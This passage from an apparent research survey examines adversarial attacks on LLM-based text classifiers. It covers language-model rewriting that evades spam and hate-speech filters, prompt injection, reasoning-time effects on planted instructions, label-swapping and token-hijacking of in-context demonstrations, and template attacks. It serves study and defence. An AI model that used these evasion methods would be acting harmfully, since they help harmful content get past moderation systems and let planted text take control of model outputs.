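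The fine-tuned version did much better on TextFooler, with a drop of 7.2%. Some of this advantage may come from familiarity, because its training pairs came partly from PromptBench, the library that also supplied the test instructions. The self-denoising prompt contains examples of repaired instructions, so the classifier is still zero-shot, but the whole system depends on demonstrations for a second task.

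### Rewriting the input with another language model

TextFooler and BERT-Attack rank words by the classifier's confidence, which many commercial services don't reveal. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who sees only the predicted label. Their attacks use language models to rewrite the whole text. In Dynamic Deceptor, their main method, one model explains the classifier's decision, another turns the explanation into advice for rewriting the text, and a third follows that advice. A fourth scores how similar the new text is to the original, and the cycle repeats up to eight times. A cheaper version, Static Deceptor, leaves the analysis to the rewriting model. With GPT-4o, it cost $0.015 per text, compared with $0.070 for Dynamic Deceptor.

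Sultana and colleagues attacked zero-shot classifiers built on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. They used only harmful texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, so the ASR here is the share of those texts that it no longer labelled harmful after the attack. The last column shows how often successful rewrites against GPT-4o also evaded a separate classifier not used in the attack.

| Task | ASR, Llama-3-70B | ASR, GPT-4o | Transfer from GPT-4o |
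|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 63.5% | 51.5% | 86.3% |
| Spam, second dataset | 61.3% | 47.4% | 99.3% |
| Hateful or offensive speech | 98.9% | 96.8% | 100% |
| Toxic comments | 86.0% | 75.0% | 68.5% |
| Fake news | 100% | 65.5% | 72.0% |

An earlier attack, PromptAttack, also uses a language model to write the altered text, but gives it fixed instructions, such as to add typos or paraphrase. It succeeded at most 1.2% of the time against these classifiers. An evaluator who ran only PromptAttack would have concluded that zero-shot GPT-4o was almost perfectly robust.

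Sultana and colleagues also tried prompt injection, where the input text contains an instruction to abandon the task and give a particular answer. It succeeded 38 to 100% of the time on Llama-3-70B, but at most 6% of the time on GPT-4o. They attribute the difference to OpenAI training GPT-4o to prioritize the operator's instructions over text from users. If they are right, post-training explains most of the gap between these two zero-shot classifiers.

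The high success rates of Dynamic Deceptor are less convincing because many rewrites may no longer belong to the harmful class. When the researchers read them, the hateful and toxic examples seemed less aggressive than the originals, so a classifier that labels them "not toxic" may well be correct. Spam messages had often lost their links and phone numbers, and some fake news had gained fictional scenarios. The similarity checker, itself a language model, had still passed these rewrites.

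This also makes the transfer results ambiguous. Other classifiers would label a rewrite as not hateful if it exploited a weakness they share, but also if it was no longer hateful. The 100% transfer rate for hate speech fits either explanation. The spam results are probably more reliable, since a message can advertise the same thing in different words. A spammer could put the missing link back, but the classifier might then label the message correctly again.

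None of the three defences they tested worked well against Dynamic Deceptor:

- **Perplexity filters**, which flag text that a language model finds improbable, missed at least 91% of the rewrites when set to flag 1% of ordinary texts.
- **A language model asked to spot manipulated text** missed at least 95%, and wrongly flagged 6 to 31% of ordinary texts.
- **Paraphrasing the text before classifying it** undid 16 to 25% of the successful attacks on spam filters and at most 10% of the others. A model that paraphrases hateful text tends to soften it further, which helps the attacker.

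The weakness extends beyond classifiers and models from 2024. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) searched for and found rewordings of a user's question that keep its meaning but make even state-of-the-art models contradict or go beyond the documents in their prompts.

### Reasoning time

Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the developer or user can often set how much. If $r$ is the reasoning and $L$ the limit on its length, the zero-shot prediction now depends on:

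$$p_L(y \mid I, x) = \sum_{r} p_L(r \mid I, x;\, \theta_0)\; p(y \mid I, x, r;\, \theta_0)$$

Raising $L$ can change the predicted label even with the same weights, instruction and input, so a robustness score for such a model is incomplete without the reasoning setting.

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, varied how long OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned. In their main test, the prompt contained an arithmetic problem and a block of text that the model was told to ignore. The attacker wrote that block to try to force a particular wrong answer, such as 42. As the models reasoned for longer, the attacks' success rate usually fell towards zero.

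More reasoning made little difference on harmful requests. An attacking language model could rephrase the request and succeed within a few attempts at every reasoning setting. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, because the rephrased request often had an answer that OpenAI's policy permits. When 40 people attacked o1-preview by hand, they needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five settings and 22.6 at the highest. The three settings in between took 15.6 to 16.8 attempts.

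*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in open models. Raising the limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens increased the share of instructions planted in its input that QwQ-32B ignored from about 35% to about 75%. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed.

These gains assume that the attacker sees only the final answer. When Wu and colleagues counted any malicious content in the reasoning as a failure, the trend reversed. R1-Qwen-14B's robustness to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20%. They explain this with a bound. If every token has at least a probability $p$ of being malicious, the chance of at least one malicious token in $L$ tokens is at least $1 - (1 - p)^L$. With $p = 0.0001$, that is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. This matters less for a film-review classifier, since only its label counts.

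McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, argue that extra computation mainly helps models whose training has prepared them for attacked inputs. They cite a version of o1 that reads images, for which the largest amount of reasoning shown reduced an attack's success rate only from 46% to 39%. In their own tests, an instruction to disregard text in an image made a robustly trained model much harder to attack but did not protect an ordinary one.

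The results from 2026 conflict. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, pressured nine reasoning models over several turns of conversation. Most were more resistant than ordinary chat models, though misleading suggestions worked on all of them. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested harmful requests whose purpose the model must infer from scattered information. With little surrounding text, the safety score rose from 72% at low reasoning effort to 91% at medium and 92% at high.

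By contrast, *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that reasoning has little influence on whether a model refuses. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) reports that reasoning makes models more vulnerable, with its measure of vulnerability rising from 20.8% at a reasoning depth of 2,048 to 33.1% at 4,096.

Two other results are closer to ordinary classification. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) added random keyboard errors to four question-answering and mathematics tasks. GPT-5.4 lost 9.3 points of accuracy in standard mode and 14.7 in thinking mode. The sample size was 100, so part of that gap could be chance, and random typos are milder than typos chosen to do harm. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) tested how well prompted models detect malicious prompts. Every model had a higher F1 score without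 thinking. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct. However, the reasoning budgets were small, at 1,024 tokens or "low" effort.

The clearest gains from reasoning come from tests where the prompt states a rule and the attacker tries to override it. In these tests, a model can reread its instructions and find the reason to resist. But when a synonym attack changes "contrived" to "engineered" in a film review, nothing in the prompt shows that the word was replaced. The gains of o1 and QwQ-32B against planted instructions are therefore poor evidence that reasoning would protect a sentiment classifier from TextFooler.

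### Whether the score belongs to the model

A zero-shot test adds no demonstrations and no task training, so there is some reason to treat the result as the model's "intrinsic" robustness. The drops in *PromptRobust* range from 8% to 69% across models, and differences that large are unlikely to come from the choice of instruction alone.

Zero-shot scores for the same named model can differ widely. *DecodingTrust* reported a robust accuracy of 78.2% for zero-shot GPT-4 on AdvGLUE, and Zhu and colleagues reported 66.9% in the same year. This 11-point gap is as large as many of the differences between models that papers report as findings. Differences in the instructions, the version of GPT-4 and the treatment of unusable replies may all have contributed.

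*Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) also objects that earlier robustness studies tested models only at inference. Those studies didn't tune the weights, and most didn't use the weights to build attacks. GPT-4o's near-perfect record against PromptAttack shows how much a weak attack can overstate a model's robustness.

Averaging over many instructions would make the score depend less on any one of them, provided the evaluator doesn't keep only the best instructions, as Zhu and colleagues did. It would not separate the effects of pre-training and post-training, or remove the effect of test sentences that the model has already seen. "Intrinsic" is therefore too strong a word for a zero-shot score, which describes a post-trained model together with a set of instructions, a labelling rule and, for recent models, a reasoning setting. The score is most informative when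 the evaluator keeps the instructions, labelling rule and reasoning setting fixed and changes one thing about the model, as in the comparison of Llama-2-7B with its chat version.

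## In-context learning: attacks on the input and on the demonstrations

In-context learning (ICL) adds labelled examples, called demonstrations, to the prompt. They usually make a classifier more accurate, but an attacker can alter them as well as the input and the instruction, which are also vulnerable in a zero-shot classifier. The damage depends on which of the three the attacker can alter. The same ICL classifier can lose about 40% of its accuracy to synonym swaps in the input and over 90% to changed labels in the demonstrations.

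### Number, choice, order and labels

An evaluator has to decide how many demonstrations to use, which ones, in what order and with what labels. These choices allow a very large number of possible prompts. SST-2, the film-review dataset, has about 67,000 training examples, and even a fixed set of eight can be ordered in 40,320 ways.

These choices affect the score even without an attack. Yu and colleagues drew the demonstrations at random three times per test and reported the spread between draws. Accuracy was 92.7% ± 3.2 points on SST-2 with eight demonstrations, and 84.3% ± 12.7 points on a set of product reviews with 16. Attacks can widen the spread. After one attack on the labels of eight demonstrations, accuracy on the product reviews was 20.2% ± 16.5 points, so a single draw could easily have given a figure near zero or near 40%.

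Adding demonstrations doesn't reliably improve accuracy or robustness. He et al. tried up to 128 demonstrations with three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and accuracy mostly peaked at 16 to 32. The effect on robustness is less predictable. When Yu et al. went from two demonstrations to 16, the relative drop in accuracy under TextFooler fell from 61% to 49% on TREC, which sorts questions into six types. It stayed near 47% on SST-2 and rose from 70% to 84% on RTE, where the model decides whether one text follows from another. Demonstrations may teach the model most on TREC, because its categories are hard to guess from their names, but that doesn't explain why robustness got worse on RTE.

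An attacker who can reach the list of demonstrations $D$ has a search problem much like the one for altering an instruction:

$$D^{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{D' \in \mathcal{C}(D)} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(I, D', x_i, y_i)$$

As before, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of allowed edits. One altered set of demonstrations, like one altered instruction, can cause mistakes on every input. An attacker who knows a particular input in advance can also tailor the demonstrations to it, which makes the search easier because the sum then has only one term. Outsiders can carry out either attack only if the demonstrations come from a source they can contribute to, such as user reports or a public dataset.

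### Seven attacks on Llama-2-7B

Yu and colleagues compared seven attacks on Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023, with eight demonstrations in the prompt. They used three collections of reviews (SST-2, MR and CR), RTE, the similar but three-way MNLI, and TREC. Three of the attacks edit the input: TextBugger, TextFooler and BERT-Attack. The other four change the demonstrations:

- AdvICL, an attack from 2023, edits up to 15% of the words and leaves the labels alone.
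- Swap-Labels finds the labels with the most influence on the prediction and replaces them with wrong ones, one at a time, until the prediction changes.
- Swap-Labels (Fix) does the same but has to keep the original proportions of the labels.
- The irrelevant-context attack replaces half of the demonstrations with unrelated sentences from news articles.

The attack success rate (ASR) here is the relative drop in accuracy. Clean accuracy on SST-2 was 92.66%. The last column gives the range across three systems that retrieve demonstrations similar to the input.

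| Attack | SST-2, random demonstrations | Six-dataset average, random | Six-dataset average, retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 37.29% | 53.56% | 49.60–50.10% |
| TextFooler | 43.69% | 55.65% | 51.51–52.42% |
| BERT-Attack | 68.40% | 67.74% | 59.82–63.48% |
| AdvICL | 33.64% | 24.13% | 27.68–31.49% |
| Swap-Labels | 92.33% | 88.78% | 88.87–91.22% |
| Swap-Labels (Fix) | 62.99% | 59.84% | 53.02–56.42% |
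| Irrelevant context | 1.69% | 4.00% | 4.82–6.37% |

Swapping the labels in the prompt cut accuracy on SST-2 to about 7%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the wrong labels must have pushed the model towards wrong answers, not just made its answers random. But the model may have copied the most common label instead of learning a reversed rule, because Swap-Labels can change nearly every label in the prompt to the same wrong one. Swap-Labels (Fix) rules out that shortcut, and its attack success rate is about 29 points lower.

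Replacing half of the demonstrations with news sentences lowered accuracy by only 4% on average, but AdvICL lowered it by 24% by editing a few words. This is probably because AdvICL searches for edits that cause errors, while the news sentences were not chosen for that purpose. In one RTE prompt, AdvICL changed "5.5 million inhabitants" to "5.5 billion" in a demonstration about Slovenia. The demonstration's label, "false", was still correct, but the model's answer to the test question about whether there was a dispute over territorial waters changed from true to false.

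The Swap-Labels figures are for a worst case. The search stops when the prediction for one particular input changes, so the attacker has to know that input and rewrite the prompt for it. Someone who slips mislabelled examples into a shared dataset doesn't know the input or control the prompt, so an ASR of 92% probably overstates what they could achieve.

Yu and colleagues also had students answer 100 RTE questions. The students got 82 to 87% right after the three input attacks, compared with a reported 88% on the unaltered questions, which suggests that most of the edits preserved the correct answer. With swapped labels, they got only 63% right. An ICL classifier is supposed to learn its task from the demonstrations, so whether following wrong labels counts as a failure of the model is debatable, but the operator gets wrong answers either way.

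### Retrieved demonstrations

In retrieval-based ICL, a search system picks the training examples most similar to each input, so the demonstrations depend on the input:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y}\; p(y \mid I, D(x), x;\, \theta_0)$$

Yu and colleagues tested three retrievers: BM25, which matches shared words, and SBERT and Instructor, which compare vector representations of the texts. Average clean accuracy rose from 79.9% to between 81.4% and 83.2%.

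Retrieval also made the input attacks less effective, lowering their average ASR by 4.87 percentage points with Instructor and by about four points with the other two retrievers. The effect varied by dataset. With SBERT, ASR fell by 14 points on TREC and nine on SST-2, hardly changed on MR and MNLI, and rose by three on RTE. SST-2 and MR both consist of film reviews, so the subject matter can't explain why SST-2 benefited more. SST-2 has eight times as many training examples as MR, which may have let the retriever find closer matches.

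Yu and colleagues report that retrieval raised the ASR of attacks on the demonstrations by 2%, and conclude that models rely too heavily on retrieved examples. Their averages support this only weakly. Across AdvICL and the two label attacks, the average change in ASR ranges from a 0.5-point drop with BM25 to a 1.5-point rise with SBERT. Retrieval made AdvICL more effective by 4 to 7 points, but made Swap-Labels (Fix) less effective by 3 to 7. Scores with random demonstrations often vary by several points between draws, so an overall change of one or two points could be chance.

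kNN-ICL, which uses stored examples differently, did much worse. It chooses the label partly by a vote among the training examples that produce the most similar model outputs. AdvICL's average success rate was 77% against kNN-ICL and 24% against plain ICL.

Retrieval may also create a weakness that none of the seven attacks targets. Since $D$ depends on $x$, editing the input may change which demonstrations appear beside it. An attacker could look for wording that retrieves examples with the wrong label, even without access to the stored examples.

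### Which models follow wrong labels

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested how model size affects the response to wrong labels. They gave each model 16 demonstrations per class on six binary classification tasks and flipped a growing share of the labels at random. A model that ignored the labels would keep its accuracy, while one that started at 80% and followed the flipped labels perfectly would end at 20%.

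Flipping every label in the demonstrations cut the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 90.3% to 22.5%, and that of Google's PaLM to as low as 31%. The accuracy of smaller models changed little and often stayed above 50%. Wei and colleagues explain that a model can use both its existing idea of what "positive" and "negative" mean and the way the demonstrations pair texts with labels, and that small models rely mostly on the meaning of the label words. When they replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which carry no such meaning, small models lost far more accuracy than large ones.

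Large models are therefore both better at learning an unfamiliar task from a prompt and easier to mislead with false demonstrations. Instruction tuning reduces the effect. Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, never scored clearly below random guessing. Similarly, when Yu and colleagues took label swaps chosen against Llama-2-7B and tried them on other models, the swaps worked less well on the instruction-tuned ones.

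The 7% accuracy of Llama-2-7B doesn't fit this pattern, because models of about that size were among those that changed little. But Wei and colleagues flipped labels without regard to the test input, while Swap-Labels picks the most damaging labels for each input. Llama-2-7B was also trained differently, so size may not be the only relevant difference.

Yu and colleagues report that larger models were more robust, with an ASR about 6% lower for Llama-2-70B than for the 13B version. The attacks came from the 7B model and may have transferred less well to a model ten times its size, so this isn't strong evidence against Wei and colleagues. The models in the flipped-label study date from 2020 to 2022, so it is uncertain how far today's heavily post-trained models would follow a full set of wrong labels.

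### Hijacking a prompt with correct labels

An operator who reads through the demonstrations may notice wrong labels. Zhou, Qiang and colleagues (2023), in *Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning*, leave the labels, the instruction and the input unchanged. Their attack appends a few tokens $\delta_k$ to the text of each demonstration, so that the model gives an answer $y_T$ of the attacker's choice whatever the input:

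$$\min_{\delta_1, \dots, \delta_K} \; -\log p(y_T \mid I, D_\delta, x;\, \theta_0), \qquad D_\delta = \big((x_1 + \delta_1, y_1), \dots, (x_K + \delta_K, y_K)\big)$$

The search resembles greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), except that it spreads the tokens over all the demonstrations instead of adding them to the input as one suffix. The attacker therefore needs access to both the model's weights and the demonstrations.

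Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models attacked, labelled 97.4% of positive reviews and 81.0% of negative ones correctly when given eight clean demonstrations from SST-2. Under attack, it labelled every review positive with eight demonstrations, but labelled 8.2% of negative reviews correctly with four and 73.4% with two. More demonstrations give the attacker more places to put tokens, so the prompt with the most demonstrations was the easiest to attack.

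Overall accuracy would understate how fully this attack controls the model's answers. If half of the reviews are positive, a model that always answers "positive" scores 50%, a relative drop of 44%. TextFooler had almost the same ASR on SST-2 in the experiments of Yu and colleagues, but it has to alter each review separately. Zhou and colleagues avoid understating the attack's effect by reporting accuracy for positive and negative reviews separately.

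Testing only with a weaker attack on the same demonstrations would have overstated Llama 3.1's robustness. Standard edits from TextAttack, a library of text attacks, lowered the model's average accuracy over the two classes only from about 89% to 85%.

This attack is more plausible when the model is openly available and a third party supplies the demonstrations than in the scenario Zhou and colleagues describe. They imagine a malicious publisher who has full access to the model and can insert tokens into a system's demonstrations, but such a publisher could bias the classifier more simply by changing the model's weights.

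### Attacks without queries

He and colleagues assume a much weaker attacker, who can only write the input and can't see the weights, query the classifier or change its demonstrations. Their ICL-Evader framework has three families of attack. Fake-claim attacks add false statements about the text's own label, template attacks imitate the layout of a prompt, and needle-in-a-haystack attacks bury the text among harmless texts.

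The main target was Llama 3.1 8B with 32 demonstrations. ASR here is the absolute drop in recall on the class the attacker wants to hide. Each cell gives the result for Llama 3.1 8B first, then for DeepSeek V3.1, a much larger model from August 2025.

| Attack family | Negative reviews | Toxic comments | Illicit promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake claim | 95.3% / 19.6% | 69.2% / 8.0% | 78.9% / 60.2% |
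| Template | 95.3% / 87.9% | 88.4% / 82.2% | 95.7% / 74.8% |
| Needle in a haystack | 95.3% / 97.9% | 83.2% / 40.8% | 47.9% / 14.5% |

Llama had caught 95.3% of the negative reviews before the attack, so an ASR of 95.3% means that it missed all of them afterwards.

The attacker had more help on Llama than the threat model allows, because He and colleagues tried many settings for each attack on the Llama classifier itself and reported the best ones. They then reused those settings on DeepSeek, so the DeepSeek results better test an attacker who can't query the classifier. On DeepSeek, the template attack still worked well, but the fake-claim attack almost failed on toxic comments. They also found that DeepSeek classified most accurately with no demonstrations. If that was the version they attacked, the DeepSeek results are for a zero-shot classifier.

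The original label may no longer be correct for some of the altered texts. A text with one negative review among 16 positive ones is mostly positive, so a classifier that answers "positive" isn't clearly wrong. A toxic comment is still toxic when harmless text surrounds it, and the needle attack was less successful on toxic comments, especially on DeepSeek.

He and colleagues also tested four older attacks, including TextFooler and TextBugger, under the same restriction. They built the altered texts against a fine-tuned BERT and transferred them to the ICL classifier. None of the four attacks succeeded more than a few percent of the time. TextFooler did best, but its success rate was still far below those of the new attacks.

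TextFooler averaged an ASR of 56% when Yu and colleagues let it query the ICL classifier directly. Their transfer experiments gave intermediate results, with most attacks built on Llama-2-7B having an ASR of 15 to 40% on other models of similar size. These experiments used RTE, where direct attacks are unusually strong, so transfer might be weaker on other tasks. Still, the results suggest that a word-level attack's success depends both on whether the attacker can query the target and on how closely the model used to build the attack resembles it.

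He and colleagues conclude that ICL classifiers have fundamentally different attack surfaces from traditional ones. TextFooler's failure is weak evidence for this, because a BERT classifier is a poor substitute for a Llama model. Two of their new attacks might also work outside ICL, since a fine-tuned classifier could also miss a toxic comment in a mass of harmless text. The template attack is the most likely to be specific to prompted models, because it exploits the lack of a firm boundary between the operator's text and the user's.

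### Adversarial examples as demonstrations

Adversarial training makes a classifier more robust by fine-tuning it on attacked examples with their correct labels. An ICL version puts such examples in the prompt instead, without changing the weights. He et al. made 10 to 15% of the 32 demonstrations adversarial. On toxic comments, the fake-claim attack's ASR fell from 62.2% to 4.6%, while clean accuracy fell only from 90.4% to 88.0%. The needle attack's ASR fell from 83.2% to 26.2%.

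The adversarial demonstrations came from training texts and the attacked inputs from test texts, so the model had not already seen the attacked comments. But the same attack methods produced both sets. An attacker who knew about the defence would use a different method, and one of the existing families, the template attack, would already work. Its ASR stayed at 88.4% on toxic comments, and the defence didn't reduce it on the other two tasks either.

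He and colleagues tried two more defences against the template attack. Warning the model about manipulated inputs had no effect on the attack. Replacing the prompt's usual separators with random strings also had no effect alone, according to the detailed results, although the paper's introduction reports a 99.1% reduction from this defence. Combining all three defences worked in some configurations, but with a large loss of clean accuracy. On toxic comments, the classifier went from catching none of the attacked texts to catching 93.6%, while its clean accuracy fell by 11.6 points. A configuration that lost only 4.2 points gave no protection against the template attack.

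The best configuration for illicit promotion caught every text altered by the template attack but lost 11.0 points of clean accuracy. It may have caught them partly because it flagged more texts of every kind. He and colleagues say in their abstract that the joint defence mitigates all the attacks with less than a 5% loss of accuracy, but these results don't support that. They have also released the defence as a tool, so an attacker who can't query the real classifier could practise on a defended copy. Their tests don't cover this case.

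DARD, the defence that Yu and colleagues propose, uses retrieval to choose the adversarial examples. They attacked training examples from RTE with TextBugger, TextFooler and BERT-Attack, kept the altered versions that fooled the model, and added them to the pool with their correct labels. When a new input arrives, the retriever can pick altered examples that resemble it. A prompt may include only one version of each example, because near-duplicates otherwise crowded out everything else. (The paper says that the altered versions came from 7,293 distinct examples, which can't be right for RTE, whose training set has 2,489.)

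Yu and colleagues report a 15% reduction in ASR, but this compares an undefended classifier that uses BM25 with a defended one that uses SBERT. The gains with the same retriever on both sides are:

| Retriever | Average ASR without DARD | Average ASR with DARD | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 74.1% | 63.0% | 11.1 |
| SBERT | 88.2% | 58.5% | 29.7 |
| Instructor | 82.5% | 71.7% | 10.8 |

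DARD therefore helped with every retriever, and its improvement with SBERT was much larger than the headline figure. Its ASR with SBERT was also slightly lower than an adversarially trained model's 60.5%, though that model had higher clean accuracy. Robust accuracy was still poor: with SBERT, the defended classifier answered only 20 to 41% of questions correctly, depending on the attack, while guessing would give about 50%.

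This test used the same three attacks that had supplied the adversarial examples. Yu and colleagues report no attack designed against DARD, such as one that edits the input until the retriever returns unhelpful examples. They tested the defence only on RTE and only against edits to the input. A large pool of stored examples may even increase the risk from an attacker who can change the examples' labels.

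Zhou and colleagues defend against their own attack by adding a few clean demonstrations before or after the altered ones. On OPT-6.7B, an open model from 2022, the attack had reduced accuracy on negative SST-2 reviews from 93.8% to 2.0%. Clean demonstrations at the front of the prompt raised it to 56.0%. However, the attacker had optimised the appended tokens for a prompt without the clean demonstrations. An attacker who expected the defence could include their own clean demonstrations while searching for tokens that still work. The attacker already has the gradient access this requires, so the 56.0% is better read as a result against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

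## Why one altered demonstration can control a prediction

Experiments on in-context learning (ICL) show that changing a few demonstrations can ruin a classifier's accuracy, but they don't explain why. Research on very small versions of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, provides part of the explanation. After training on simple regression problems, such a network handles demonstrations much as a basic learning algorithm handles training data. The algorithm doesn't discard suspicious examples, so one example with an extreme label can change its output by any amount.

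### ICL as one step of gradient descent

In these regression problems, each prompt has a hidden weight vector $w$, and each demonstration pairs an input vector $x_i$ with a numerical label $y_i = w^\top x_i$. The prompt ends with a query $x_q$ after $n$ demonstrations, and the model has to predict $w^\top x_q$. Because $w$ changes from prompt to prompt, the model has to infer it from the demonstrations.

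Gradient descent would start from a guess $v = 0$, measure the squared error on the demonstrations, and move $v$ in the direction that reduces the error fastest. With step size $\eta$, one step gives:

$$\ell(v) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (v^\top x_i - y_i)^2, \qquad v_1 = -\eta \nabla \ell(0) = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i$$

The prediction for the query is then $v_1^\top x_q = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i^\top x_q$.

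Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a single attention layer can compute this sum. Attention scores each demonstration against the query and uses the scores to weight the information it takes from them. Here the score is $x_i^\top x_q$ and the information is the label $y_i$. The match is exact only if the layer leaves out softmax, the step that normally turns the scores into positive weights adding up to one. Researchers call a network without softmax a linear transformer. Its training can also replace the step size with a matrix $\Gamma$:

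$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\, x_i^\top \Gamma\, x_q$$

The "step" takes place within one forward pass, the computation that turns a prompt into an output, and changes none of the network's weights.

When von Oswald and colleagues trained a one-layer linear transformer on such problems, its predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) proves that an idealised form of training produces the formula above, and *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) shows that no single layer of this kind can do better.

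### Solving for the label

The formula is a sum with one term per demonstration, so an attacker who controls one label can solve for the value that produces any output they want. Call the target $y_{\text{bad}}$ and suppose that the attacker controls $y_1$:

$$y_1 = \frac{n\, y_{\text{bad}} - \sum_{i=2}^{n} y_i\, x_i^\top \Gamma\, x_q}{x_1^\top \Gamma\, x_q}$$

Suppose there are four one-dimensional demonstrations, every input (including the query) is 1, every label is 2, and $\Gamma = 1$. The clean prediction is $(2+2+2+2)/4 = 2$. To force a prediction of −5, the attacker must make the four labels add up to −20. The three untouched labels add up to 6, so the attacker sets $y_1 = -26$.

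If the label has to stay at 2, the attacker can change the input instead. Setting $x_1 = -13$ contributes the same −26 to the sum.

More demonstrations make the attack more conspicuous without preventing it. With 40 demonstrations instead of four, the altered label would have to be −278.

Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, turned this argument into a theorem. It covers a one-layer linear transformer trained on an unlimited supply of noise-free regression tasks, with infinitely small gradient steps and a particular choice of starting weights. The query comes from a standard normal distribution. At any point in training, and for any target $y_{\text{bad}}$, the following hold with probability 1:

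- If $x_{\text{adv}}$ is a fresh draw from the standard normal distribution, some label $y_{\text{adv}}$ exists such that replacing any one demonstration with $(x_{\text{adv}}, y_{\text{adv}})$ makes the output exactly $y_{\text{bad}}$.
- For any nonzero label $y_{\text{adv}}$, some input $x_{\text{adv}}$ exists with the same effect.

The attacker can alter only the input or only the label, leaving the other looking ordinary. The qualifier "with probability 1" excludes coincidences such as $x_1^\top \Gamma x_q = 0$, where altering the label would have no effect. The attacker needs to know the model's weights, the other demonstrations and the query, because the solution depends on all of them.

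Anwar and colleagues attribute the weakness to the learning algorithm, which can't identify and remove outliers. Ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting a line, can't do this either. Other architectures may be able to learn how. *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?* (2025) analyses Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, after training on prompts that contain corrupted demonstrations. A nonlinear gate in the trained model suppresses demonstrations with outliers and favours clean ones close to the query.

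### Transformers with more layers

The theorem doesn't cover ordinary transformers, which have softmax and many layers. Anwar and colleagues therefore trained small models with the GPT-2 architecture on the same kind of regression, using 20-dimensional inputs and 40 demonstrations. Their main model had eight layers and 6.4 million parameters and was not trained on any text. They used 100 steps of gradient descent to search for altered demonstrations, then measured how far the prediction was from the attacker's target.

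Altering the input of one demonstration was enough to bring the prediction very close to the target, while attacks on labels usually had to alter several labels. One likely reason is that an attacker can adjust 20 numbers in an input but only one in a label.

The search may also have been too weak. A similar attack on ordinary least squares did poorly with one label, even though, algebraically, a suitable label almost always exists, so that failure must come from the search, which took a fixed number of small steps. The GPT-2-style models may therefore be more vulnerable to a single altered label than the experiment suggests.

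Adversarial training helped considerably, and it worked about equally well whether the researchers trained models on attacked prompts from the start or added a shorter period of adversarial fine-tuning at the end. Training with three altered demonstrations per prompt also made the models much more robust to attacks that altered seven. The test attacks were adaptive and used 100 gradient steps, compared with five in training. Training against altered labels moderately reduced accuracy on clean prompts, while training against altered inputs reduced it very little.

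In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, Kumano (2026) proves a related result for attacks on the query when the demonstrations are clean. In a family of two-class problems, a deep enough linear transformer with adversarial pretraining approaches the lowest error any classifier can achieve under attack, even on tasks it has not seen. Standard pretraining can't achieve this, regardless of the amount of data. But adversarial pretraining can lower clean accuracy, and robust prediction needs more demonstrations.

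Anwar and colleagues found that longer prompts made attacks less effective when the attacker could alter a fixed number of demonstrations, but made little difference when the attacker could alter a fixed proportion. The one-step formula would predict the same, since each of the $n$ demonstrations contributes $1/n$ of the total.

The formula is a poor guide to which altered demonstrations will work, though. Attacks derived from it made the predictions of GPT-2-style models much less accurate but didn't make them reach the target value, so these models evidently don't perform one gradient step. Attacks also transferred poorly between the models and ordinary least squares, although those built on least squares transferred better than those built on the models.

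Attacks transferred well between models with three or six layers, but often failed to transfer between larger models that differed only in their random seed. Anwar and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn different algorithms from the same training, but acknowledge that they may instead use the same algorithm with different parameters. In either case, someone who develops an attack on a copy with a different seed may still cause errors without being able to choose the answer.

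### Correct demonstrations that mislead

An extreme label such as −26 is easy to spot and impossible in a yes-or-no task. *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks that use only true statements. GPT-2 completes "Rafael Nadal's best sport is" with "tennis". If the prompt first repeats "Rafael Nadal is not good at playing basketball", the answer eventually changes to "basketball". This took two repetitions for GPT-2 small, eight for medium and 11 for large.

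Their theory replaces the sentences with vectors. The correct label is +1 or −1, depending on which side of a boundary the input falls. The boundary differs between prompts but stays close to an average one, which the model has memorised in training and can use without demonstrations. The attacker takes the query, moves it to the boundary, gives it the opposite label and repeats the resulting demonstration $N$ times. A point just across the boundary has the opposite label, so the demonstration is correct, or as close to correct as possible.

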